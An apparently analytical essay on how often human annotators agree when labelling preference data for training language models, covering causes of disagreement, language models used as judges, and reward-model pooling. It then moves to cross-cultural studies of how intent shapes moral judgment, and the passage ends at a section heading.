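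Forcing people to choose has the opposite effect, because those with no preference must still pick an answer. Meta's training data contains many such choices. On helpfulness, its reward model predicted the annotator's choice 81 percent of the time when she had rated one answer significantly better, but only 55 percent of the time when she had rated the difference negligible or was unsure. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences from their data, so choices that the crowdworkers considered nearly equal can't explain their low figure of 63 percent.

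Agreement also depends on which answers people compare. Stiennon's researchers agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries by the same trained model. They agreed about 80 percent of the time on the easiest, between a summary by a less trained model and one by the person who wrote the post. For Llama 2, annotators agreed less when the two models had similar overall success rates and more when one was clearly better. Jin and colleagues drew their answers from 65 models, the largest more than 400 times the size of the smallest, so many of their pairs may have been easy to judge.

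In some close calls, each answer is better in a different way. Stiennon and colleagues give an example to show labelers weighing accuracy against coverage. A Reddit user, whose mother had left when she was 14, was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, because she feared she would cry and offend her. One summary of her post mentioned doubts about her bridal party and about trying on dresses, though she had not quite expressed the latter. The other was accurate but reported only that she might cry and offend her future mother-in-law. Four labelers preferred the first summary and three preferred the second, and neither choice looks like a mistake.

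As models improve, annotators may more often have to choose between two good answers. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted people's choices less accurately when both answers had high rewards. They suggest several reasons, including that good answers are harder to tell apart and that their data contained fewer of them. If a company's annotators agree less each year, the reason may be that its models have improved.

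### More labels for each pair

Combining several annotators' labels can show what kind of disagreement they have. In the part of Stiennon's data with enough repeated labels, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three did so 77 percent of the time.

A majority of three annotators matched a researcher on 77 percent of pairs, very close to the 78 percent expected if the disagreements were independent mistakes. If annotators had disagreed because they chose at random on unclear pairs, the figure would have stayed at 72 percent. The increase from 72 percent suggests that many disagreements were about pairs on which most people shared a preference, though a consistent minority with different standards could also produce it.

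How accurate a reward model can become depends on why contractors disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72 percent of the choices made by contractors whose labels they were trained on, and 70 percent of those made by other contractors. This is close to how often one contractor matched another. If the disagreements were slips, a model that always picked the answer most contractors favored would match a contractor's choice about 84 percent of the time. If they were coin tosses, no model could exceed about 73 percent.

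### Hiring people who agree

Some of the agreement in these figures comes from how researchers choose and train annotators. Suppose the researchers and 60 percent of applicants prefer short answers, while the other 40 percent of applicants prefer long ones. Two applicants picked at random would agree 52 percent of the time on pairs that differ only in length. If the researchers hire only applicants who agree with them, the annotators will always agree on these pairs, even though the applicants, and perhaps the users, are still divided.

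Real selection is less extreme but has the same kind of effect. Stiennon's new labelers practiced on a shared set of summaries, and for some of these they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only labelers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They continued to measure agreement, discussed disputed cases with labelers, and fired the weakest performers. This may explain why labelers matched researchers at least as often as researchers matched each other. When researchers discussed a comparison among themselves, their agreement rose to about 95 percent.

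To choose annotators for InstructGPT, the researchers compared applicants' rankings of answers with their own and looked for about 75 percent agreement. They also considered how well applicants recognized and handled sensitive content. Bai and colleagues chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not select for agreement, which may partly explain the lower figure of 63 percent.

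Selecting annotators doesn't fully explain how often they agree. Contractors who had not taken OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for those who had passed it. The reason is unclear, but the untested contractors may have judged easier pairs. Stiennon and colleagues also found that removing labelers with low agreement did not make the reward model more accurate. Removing them might have helped if they had merely been careless, so their labels probably contained useful information.

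Training people to agree is reasonable when the researchers know what criteria they want and need help applying them. But the resulting agreement is weak evidence of how far people would agree without instruction. If the wedding dress labelers had learned that accuracy always comes before coverage, they would have agreed on that pair, but the woman who wrote the post might still have preferred the other summary.

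### Annotators and the people who asked

Customers wrote about four fifths of the requests in the training data for InstructGPT's reward model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, because labelers saw only the request, what a user intended could differ from what the labeler thought they intended. Labelers marked about 8 percent of these training requests as ambiguous, but they could mark only the ambiguity they noticed. For example, an annotator who has only ever had moths in her wardrobe may find Dana's question clear, and so may all her colleagues.

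Measuring target agreement requires labels from both an outsider and the person who asked. The comparison of Anthropic's researchers with its crowdworkers comes close to this, because the crowdworkers had written the messages themselves. If we treat the crowdworkers as the askers and the researchers as the outsiders, the outsiders chose the answer the asker preferred 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

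That figure has several weaknesses as a measure of how well annotators serve ordinary users. It rests on about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspect were an unrepresentative sample. In nearly a third of the data they were drawn from, crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The crowdworkers were also paid to hold conversations, so they may have cared less about the answers than someone with a real problem to solve. Some of the disagreement may reflect different standards of quality rather than a misunderstanding of what the crowdworker wanted.

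*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes how visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type their own question, receive answers from two unnamed models and say which is better. Zheng and colleagues compared about 3,000 of these votes with the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-4 matched the visitors 64 percent of the time with ties included and 87 percent with ties excluded. On the 80 set questions, it matched the graduate students 66 and 85 percent of the time, respectively. It therefore agreed with people who had asked the question about as often as with people who had not, though the questions and the competing models differed. The comparison did not include a test of how well another person would have predicted the visitors' votes.

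Judges agree much more when they don't have to infer what the user wants. For *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025), four researchers and a language model checked whether 200 answers followed a preference the user had stated. The model agreed with the majority of the researchers with a kappa of 0.85. If Dana had written that her moths were in the wardrobe, nearly everybody would presumably have chosen the same answer. But checking an answer against one stated preference is also easier than comparing two answers overall, so stating the preference may explain only part of the high agreement.

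### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly replace annotators with language models, which are faster and cheaper. To justify this, researchers often show that a model agrees with people at least as often as people agree with each other. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with the graduate students on 85 percent of first-turn comparisons without ties, while two students agreed with each other on 81 percent. Two of the three doctoral students in the study by Jin and colleagues agreed with each of six models more often than with either of the other students.

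A judge can pass this test without understanding users any better than a person does. If two people agree 81 percent of the time because each picks the answer most people favor 89 percent of the time, a judge that always picked that answer would match each of them 89 percent of the time. It would do better than a second person only because it lacked that person's mistakes and individual tastes. For the same reason, Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on many crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers themselves did.

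A model also looks better when it is compared with the average of several people than when it is compared with one person. In *Clarify User Expertise*, the mean AC2 was 0.72 between participants and 0.79 between the model and the participants' combined scores, which are steadier than any one participant's. *HumanAgencyBench* makes a fairer comparison by measuring both the model and individual workers against an average. OpenAI's o3 had an alpha of 0.58 with the workers' average score, while a single worker had an alpha of 0.32 with the average of the others. If alpha behaves like a correlation here, two individual workers would correlate at about 0.2. When the researchers read cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they usually agreed with o3, and they thought the workers might have lacked knowledge or time.

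Accuracy is easier to check when an answer is objectively right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten math questions, showing the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 when it first solved each problem separately and used its own solution as a reference, so the answers it was judging could mislead it even on problems it was able to solve. To test whether length swayed the models, the researchers padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list already in the answer. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude each preferred the padded answer 21 times, and GPT-4 did so twice. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may be much harder to mislead.

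Showing people a model's judgment can also increase their agreement with it. When a graduate student's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the student GPT-4's judgment. Students called it reasonable in 75 percent of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34 percent. They may have recognized a mistake or deferred to a fluent explanation. If agreement is measured after people see the model's judgment, the two opinions are no longer independent.

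The six models in the study by Jin and colleagues agreed with each other 93 percent of the time on average, and with the students 83 percent of the time. Some of the models' consistency came from the procedure. Each model scored every answer for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, and the researchers averaged the scores over both orders of presentation. The students only chose an answer or called a tie.

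In the Chatbot Arena votes, agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Excluding ties, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with each other 96 percent of the time, but with the visitors only 83 and 84 percent of the time. If the models' disagreements with visitors had been unrelated, the two models would have agreed about 72 percent of the time. Their higher agreement implies that both chose the answer the visitor had voted against in roughly one case in seven. These figures cannot distinguish between a bias shared by the models, such as favoring long answers, and unusual tastes or careless voting among the visitors.

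The 96 percent figure excludes ties, so it covers only about half of the comparisons. It also leaves out many inconsistent verdicts, because the researchers counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when they swapped the order of the answers. With ties included, the two models agreed 68 percent of the time.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* proposes replacing a single judge with a panel of diverse models. A panel can average out mistakes that differ between its members, but GPT-3.5 and Claude made few such mistakes. When both gave a definite verdict, they disagreed in only 4 percent of cases.

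## Why annotators disagree and what their labels measure

Suppose 60 percent of annotators choose the clothes answer to Dana's question about moths, and 40 percent choose the kitchen answer. Perhaps one answer is right and some annotators missed it because they were tired or misread the guidelines. Or perhaps annotators have stable but different views about what makes an answer good. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise if it comes from mistakes, and signal if the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. It argues that researchers should correct the noise but record and study the signal. Many annotators may also have no settled view and choose only because the form requires an answer.

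These explanations make different predictions:

| Why annotators disagree | The same person judges again | Many more people judge | Experts judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips around one right answer | Usually repeats her answer | The majority settles on the right answer | They agree more |
| Stable, different views | Repeats her answer | The split stays the same | They agree more only if their training gave them the same view |
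| No settled view | Often changes her answer | The split settles near even | They agree more only if expertise gives them a view |

Asking more people is the weakest test, because the average becomes stable in all three cases. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about where advertisements should appear in a model's answers and repeatedly split the data into random halves. The overall preferences had a reliability of about 0.97, but this does not show whether individuals agreed.

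### Asking the same people again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. They repeated their choice 74 percent of the time when they had first called an answer much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. In some of the other 24 comparisons, they may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the opposite answer.

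This is in the same range as the agreement between different annotators in the previous section. A person who has a usual preference for each pair but departs from it one time in five will match her earlier choice 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two such people with the same usual preferences will match each other equally often. Slips of this size could account for much of the disagreement reported between annotators. But the study's figure comes from only ten people, and nobody else judged their pairs, so we can't tell whether they would have disagreed with others more than with themselves.

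People were more consistent with their own earlier ratings in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Different people agreed much less, with an alpha of 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. This suggests that each person had their own stable standard. But one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, and two different people's ratings may often have been that close too. Judging similarity is also a different task from choosing the better answer.

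### Conflicting scores for similar prompts

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should check whether annotators have preferences before working out how to combine those preferences. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) It cites a 1964 study by Converse in which people asked the same political questions months apart gave nearly random answers on some issues.

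*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a data set in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked with 21 language models about subjects they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant scored every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", and the researchers recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100. Participants had no guidelines on what a good answer was.

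Ghafouri and colleagues paired prompts written by the same person if software measured their similarity in meaning as at least 0.9 out of 1. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's scores differed by 15 points or more. The median annotator gave inconsistent scores on 56 percent of their pairs.

Participants were scoring answers, so one person could reasonably give different scores when the prompts were similar. Of 136 conflicting pairs that the researchers examined more closely, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers. In the other 70, the person had scored two different answers to the same prompt, and one may have been better.

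PRISM's design produces many such pairs. Four answers to one prompt make six pairs, so its 8,011 opening prompts could supply about 48,000. Ghafouri and colleagues checked their threshold on a pool of 43,933 pairs, 55 percent of which conflict. The rate stays between 54 and 55 percent whether the minimum similarity between prompts is 0.6 or 1. If the conflicts came from people failing to treat like cases alike, the rate should fall as the prompts become more similar. The 56 percent figure therefore probably measures mainly how often people liked one model's answer better than another's. In the smaller pool that contains the 136 conflicts, the rate is only 20 percent.

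Better evidence of inconsistency comes from the 44 of the 136 pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points. One person greeted a model with "Hello" three times, got the same friendly reply each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no preference to report. They called another 14 constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unformed opinion.

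The researchers inferred these causes from the content of the conversations, without asking the people involved. They also acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are, because they examined only conflicting scores. Some of the swings may have a simpler explanation. Participants scored up to four opening answers side by side, so the same greeting could look better next to a poor reply than next to a good one.

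In a second data set, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The median person's scores conflicted on 37 percent of similar pairs. But about two thirds of the conflicts came from four of the seven pairs, where the researchers thought one prompt deserved a higher score. People scored the prompts in the other three pairs, which the researchers considered equivalent, more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person scored a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The average scores for these two prompts were 80 and 65, so the wording seems to have moved many people in the same direction. They may have reacted to superficial phrasing or noticed a difference the researchers considered unimportant.

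Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. By that measure, someone who carefully separates mild cases from severe ones can look less consistent than someone who rates everything in the theme 100. The reversals show that the majority's verdict can depend on which annotators are included, but they don't show that the remaining annotators had more genuine preferences.

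### When the annotators are psychiatrists

If annotators disagree because they lack knowledge, experts should agree more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to judge 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session on how to use the scales, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the severity of possible harm.

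Agreement was poor on all eight. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in individual scores comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that might support suicidal thoughts than about answers concerning ADHD.

The experts agreed least about "boundaries", or how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of a language model, where alpha was −0.20. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. Careless slips could not produce such a regular pattern. In later interviews, Expert C reported giving a high score only if the answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI. Expert A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

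Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different professional frameworks. They say Expert A put safety first, Expert B cared most about whether a person would go on to seek help, and Expert C focused on cultural context. The interviews support this, but with only three psychiatrists, a professional framework is hard to separate from a personal habit of scoring strictly. The psychiatrists may also have worked out some of their reasons after scoring, and they did not rate any answer twice. Expert C's harm scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale but elsewhere treats high harm scores as more harmful.

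The negative alpha also overstates how much the psychiatrists would disagree about which of two answers is better. If one rater gave every answer a 2 and another gave every answer a 4, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither had expressed a preference for any answer. Psychiatrists who use the scale differently might still agree if they had to choose between two answers. On boundaries, they would presumably also agree about whether an answer mentions that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. They disagree about which of these an answer needs, and training them to read answers more carefully would not settle that.

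### What the disagreements are about

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotator, and notes that these sources can interact. They do so when annotators interpret Dana's ambiguous question based on their own moth problems.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two data sets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, to find out which sources of disagreement matter most for preference labels. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Annotators disputed 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of disputed pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so their shares add up to more than 100 percent.

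| Apparent cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer was | 10% | 10% |
| An ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model could or couldn't do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
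| Both answers refused, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors or invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disputes come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. The table makes this plausible, since reasonable people can want different amounts of detail. But the researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers and did not ask the annotators to judge again. Two answers may differ in length without either annotator having a stable preference about length. The shares also cover only disputed pairs, so we can't tell from them whether differences in length are less common where annotators agree. Three of the researchers labeled the causes of 50 further disputes from each data set and agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

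Choices by users of many models also point to differences in taste. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated how much weight each user gave to the features of an answer. Among answers with the same accuracy score, users differed most over links, emoji and tables, and 46 percent disliked emoji. A user with average tastes would choose an answer scored 10 out of 10 for accuracy over an otherwise similar answer scored 7 only 57 percent of the time. Sixteen percent of users gave accuracy no weight, which may be because some didn't care about it and others couldn't tell which answer was accurate.

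### Acceptable answers and chosen answers

A forced choice can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. Two annotators might both think that either answer would help Dana, but pick different ones when they have to choose.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, let people accept as many answers as they liked. Twenty Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, work and the use of Malay in private companies. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer acceptable or unacceptable and explained why. Chua and colleagues illustrate the problem with choosing a single answer with the question of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963, so people may reasonably accept either year.

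A majority of the judges approved at least two of the three answers for 79 percent of the prompts. Chua and colleagues call the extra answers a hidden consensus, because a system that keeps only the most popular answer would discard them. But the 79 percent is not evidence that the judges shared a view about which answers were acceptable. The judges accepted 65 percent of all answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, a majority would have approved at least two answers for about 80 percent of prompts.

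In 70 percent of cases, a judge in the study accepted at least two of the three answers. A forced choice would have recorded only the answer the judge picked, not that the judge also approved of another. Because participants did not also pick a favorite, the study can't show how often people who disagree in a forced choice would accept each other's answers.

### How much background explains

If annotators' views are stable, some of the differences between them might come from nationality, age or religion. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that background had a limited influence on which topics people raised, and people of many backgrounds raised each topic. Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a language model. Most considered factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed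 much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26.

Country seems to explain little of the variation between individuals. In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a study of attitudes to chatbots as a source of emotional support, country accounted for 4 to 6 percent of the variation in how useful, beneficial and trustworthy people thought the chatbots were. In a model of this kind, the other 94 to 96 percent is normally what remains after accounting for demographics, so most of it is variation among people with similar backgrounds. This does not support the study's inference that demographic characteristics must be the main cause of the differences. The study also measured general attitudes, not ratings of particular answers.

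Studies in which people compared actual answers found similar results. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), people in five countries chose between model-generated answers to 60 everyday prompts. The researchers had selected some of the answers to reflect opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones. Preferences differed substantially within every country. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared models' marketing ideas, respondents from Australia and Britain tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favored OpenAI's o3. The gaps between models were small, and age and gender did not significantly change the ranking.

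Background does not seem to predict who will be inconsistent either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in their measure. A company therefore can't expect to remove inconsistency by recruiting a particular kind of annotator. Group differences this small are little help in predicting how any one person will respond, but they can still shift the average of a large panel, as they did in the study of the car chase.

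### What annotators believe about the model

An annotator's choice can also depend on what she thinks the model will do with it. Suppose she compares a car that takes a short cliff road with one that takes a longer inland road. She may prefer the faster cliff road if she thinks the car drives well, but the inland road if she thinks it drives badly, even though neither car crashed in the videos she saw. Two annotators who care equally about speed and safety could then give opposite labels.

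In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated driving. Some participants first watched a car drive safely, others watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. All of them then chose between fast and cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips, in which the car always drove legally. People who had seen the crash chose caution more often than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015).

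The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis included 46 people per group and only the choices they felt extremely confident about. The experiment also did not involve chat. Still, an annotator who thinks a language model often invents facts might similarly prefer a cautious answer that she would find irritating from a reliable model. If so, labels from a few years ago may partly reflect what people then believed models could do, even if their wishes have not changed.

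### What pooling does to a 60/40 split

When 60 percent of annotators choose the clothes answer, a reward model that pools everyone's labels should score it about 0.4 higher than the kitchen answer, as the previous section explained. That small difference preserves the size of the split, but the next stage of training can remove it. Suppose the language model begins by giving each answer half the time, and developers then train it to earn high rewards, with a penalty for departing from its original behavior. The best policy gives the clothes answer with odds of

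e^(0.405/β) to 1,

where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model gives the clothes answer 60 percent of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds are 58 to 1, and it does so 98 percent of the time. A modest majority among annotators has become a nearly fixed rule for every user.

Many developers discard minority labels even earlier. According to Zhang and colleagues, they usually replace the individual labels with the majority's choice before training the reward model, which then can't distinguish a 60 percent majority from a unanimous one. Keeping every label did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models gave disputed pairs smaller differences in reward than other pairs. Ordinary reward models, including those trained on every label, scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

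Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model that predicts the average and variance of opinions about each answer. This model can distinguish between two pairs of answers that both split annotators 60 to 40, whereas a model that gives each answer a single reward represents both pairs with the same difference of 0.4. Suppose annotators' opinions of the difference between the answers average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4 for the first pair, and 1 with a standard deviation of 4 for the second. Zhang and colleagues treat a difference of less than 0.5 as a tie and one of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. About 77 percent of annotators would then call the first pair a tie. Only about 10 percent would call the second pair a tie, while 45 percent would strongly prefer one answer and 27 percent the other.

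Zhang and colleagues designed models to predict a range of opinion. These models scored between 0.58 and 0.65 at identifying disputed pairs, which is better than chance but far from reliable. An earlier model of this kind scored 0.55 and 0.57. One of the new models also predicted individual choices as accurately as ordinary reward models. Developers could use such a model to set disputed pairs aside, or to train a language model to respond differently when people are likely to disagree. The language model could, for example, ask Dana where the moths are.

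But automatic judges may discourage this. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge that picked a winner in 74 percent of disputed MultiPref pairs, about as often as in pairs where annotators agreed. For ambiguous requests, it scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, but answers that asked for clarification 6.9.

Another alternative to pooling is to adapt answers to each user, but that requires knowing when the user wants a personalized answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users did not prefer answers from models that could draw on their past conversations and recent experiences. With ordinary instructions, users preferred the personalized answer 39 percent of the time and the other answer 42 percent. When the instructions encouraged models to use personal information wherever possible, the figures were 35 and 49 percent.

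A range of opinion also doesn't show who holds each view or whether they would give the same answer again. If 40 percent of annotators consistently want the kitchen answer, developers could serve them better by finding out who they are, but if everyone sometimes picks it for no particular reason, there is no such group to find. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to keep each annotator's labels separate and have each annotator label some pairs twice. Jafari and colleagues also suggest asking experts to describe their professional framework before they start and storing the description with their ratings. Developers could then choose a standard openly instead of averaging several and training on a score that none of the experts would have given.

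## What varies between cultures

Nationality explained little of the variation in chatbot users' attitudes. Anthropologists have looked for larger differences among people who live in very different ways, mostly by asking how these people judge someone who causes harm.

Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020), in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, quote an account of a death among the Eastern Toraja, a farming people in Indonesia. Two men were spending the night on an eel-bridge when one cut the other's leg, mistaking it for an eel. The injured man bled to death, and the other paid a fine of two buffaloes.

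The Toraja treated accidental killing and murder differently, though the fine alone might suggest otherwise. The relatives of someone killed by accident might demand the killer's life, but the ethnographers knew of no case where that demand was accepted. The fine reflects how much weight the Toraja gave to the lack of intent, not whether they recognized it. In other places, people may recognize an accident but think it improper to speculate aloud about what somebody was thinking. People in two cultures can therefore judge the same harm differently without disagreeing about what the person intended.

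### Whether everyone reads minds

Most of the evidence suggests that people everywhere can read intentions. The Shuar of Ecuador could tell a chase from a fight as well as Germans. Psychologists have compared cultures with false-belief tests, which show whether someone understands that another person will act on a mistaken belief. The anthropologist Dan Sperber says that a 2013 false-belief study in several traditional societies established that early mindreading is universal (*How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, Cognition and Culture).

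Children seem to infer what others think and feel even where adults discourage it. Bambi Schieffelin found that adults among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea don't guess aloud what infants are thinking. When a child mentions somebody's feelings, adults correct the child by naming the visible behavior, such as crying instead of sadness. Curtin and colleagues point out that the children must have begun to infer mental states with few examples to copy.

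Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, discuss the more radical possibility that mindreading is a cultural invention, like the bicycle. People who grow up with bicycles ride them without effort, but nobody can ride where there are no bicycles. If judging others by their beliefs and intentions is a similar skill, people whose culture doesn't teach it could not do it at all.

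Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy people understand the role of intention well when they reason about wrongs such as property damage. Somebody who accidentally breaks a neighbor's bucket or kills a neighbor's chicken apologizes and replaces it, while somebody who does so deliberately has to answer to a village assembly and pay punitive damages. But many people in Madagascar believe that incest causes crops to fail and children to die, whether or not the couple knew they were related, and innocent people have to help pay for the ritual that repairs the damage. Astuti and Bloch argue that people understand the role of intention even in the case of incest, but are also thinking about the more disturbing question of what incest would mean for society.

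People in different cultures can have different ideas of what a mind is. Curtin and colleagues cite anthropologists who identified six theories of mind around the world. These differ over whether one mind can enter another, whether thoughts by themselves cause things to happen, and whether it is acceptable to guess what others are thinking. An observer who believes that minds can enter each other may explain a strange act in ways that would not occur to most people in Los Angeles. Such an observer could be excellent at recognizing a chase or a false belief and still make different attributions in harder cases.

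### Opacity of mind

Anthropologists use the term "opacity of mind" for beliefs and norms that treat other people's thoughts as unknowable. Aiyana Willard, who studied them in Fiji, says in Medical Xpress' *An accident?* (2019) that such beliefs occur throughout the South Pacific and in parts of Central America and the Arctic. Many of these societies consider it unacceptable to speculate publicly about what somebody was thinking, and people who gossip about others' intentions may face sanctions. Some groups reportedly regard even introspection as suspicious. According to Willard, this means people should judge an action by its outcome, because nobody can be certain of the intention behind it.

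People can have a norm against talking about other people's minds and still think about them. The anthropologist Alan Rumsey studied the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea, who say that other minds are unknowable. In transcripts of their legal disputes, they almost never attributed a specific thought to another person, and they argued that only God could know why someone had committed an offense. Ku Waru parents and young children also mentioned beliefs and desires much less often than comparable North American families, but they mentioned lying and deceit much more often.

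Rumsey concluded that the Ku Waru read each other's intentions as constantly as anyone else. In his view, they appeal to the opacity of minds because people hide or misrepresent what they think, so listeners should be wary of what anyone says about their own reasons. Barrett and Saxe suggest that societies with this norm may be especially vigilant about other people's minds. If so, how much a society seems to talk about minds depends on which words researchers count. The Ku Waru would rank below North Americans on words for beliefs and desires but above them on words for deception.

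Rumsey's interpretation also raises a problem for measures of target agreement, because a Ku Waru listener might reasonably object that the target's own account should be trusted least.

### Ten societies and four kinds of wrong

Clark Barrett, the anthropologist who had tested the Shuar, led the largest comparison of how people in different societies weigh intentions. His team wanted to know whether people everywhere judge an action by the person's intentions as well as its consequences. Saxe (2016), in *Moral status of accidents*, calls this a candidate for a universal principle of morality. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale traditional societies, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania and Himba herders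 in Namibia. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

The stories were about a man who took someone's bag, poisoned a village well, struck another person or broke a food taboo. Each had four versions. In one, he simply did it. In another, he did it by accident, such as by mistaking the bag for his own or tripping and hitting somebody as he fell. The other two versions did not mention what he intended, but gave him a reason to do it or a reason not to. For example, the bag contained either expensive things or nothing of value.

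Each participant heard four stories, one in each version, and rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him. Having a reason to commit the act changed these judgments about as much as committing it deliberately did. Barrett and colleagues therefore grouped deliberate and motivated acts as "high intent", and accidental acts and acts the man had a motive not to commit as "low intent".

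High intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgment by five. For example, if half of listeners would call a low-intent act at least "bad" (odds of 1 to 1), 83 percent would say this about the high-intent version (odds of 5 to 1). Intent made the most difference for theft, where it multiplied the odds by 20, which would raise the share from 50 to 95 percent. The factor was 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for food taboos. The effect for food taboos would raise the share from 50 to 60 percent and was not quite statistically significant.

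Societies also differed in how much intent mattered. The effects were largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and there was no significant overall effect among the Himba or the people of Yasawa, an island in Fiji. In the team's statistical model, intent would matter in most societies, multiplying the odds by about 3 in a society one standard deviation below the average and by about 8 in one equally far above it.

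In a second set of stories, a man struck someone and had a possible excuse. Self-defense and the need to get past someone to put out a fire were strong excuses nearly everywhere. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, people also largely excused a man who was mentally ill, or who wrongly believed he was breaking up a real fight. On Yasawa, neither reduced the blame. Curtin and colleagues note that the Himba did not judge these stories. No society excused a man who believed that hitting weak people is admirable because it toughens them up.

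The excuses that worked on Yasawa involved something bystanders could see, such as a knife or a fire, while those that failed involved a delusion or a false belief. The article does not discuss this difference. Yasawans may be willing to consider someone's reason for acting only when others can see it. This would fit with thinking that minds are opaque, but two excuses of each kind are not enough to establish it.

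### What the answers from Yasawa mean

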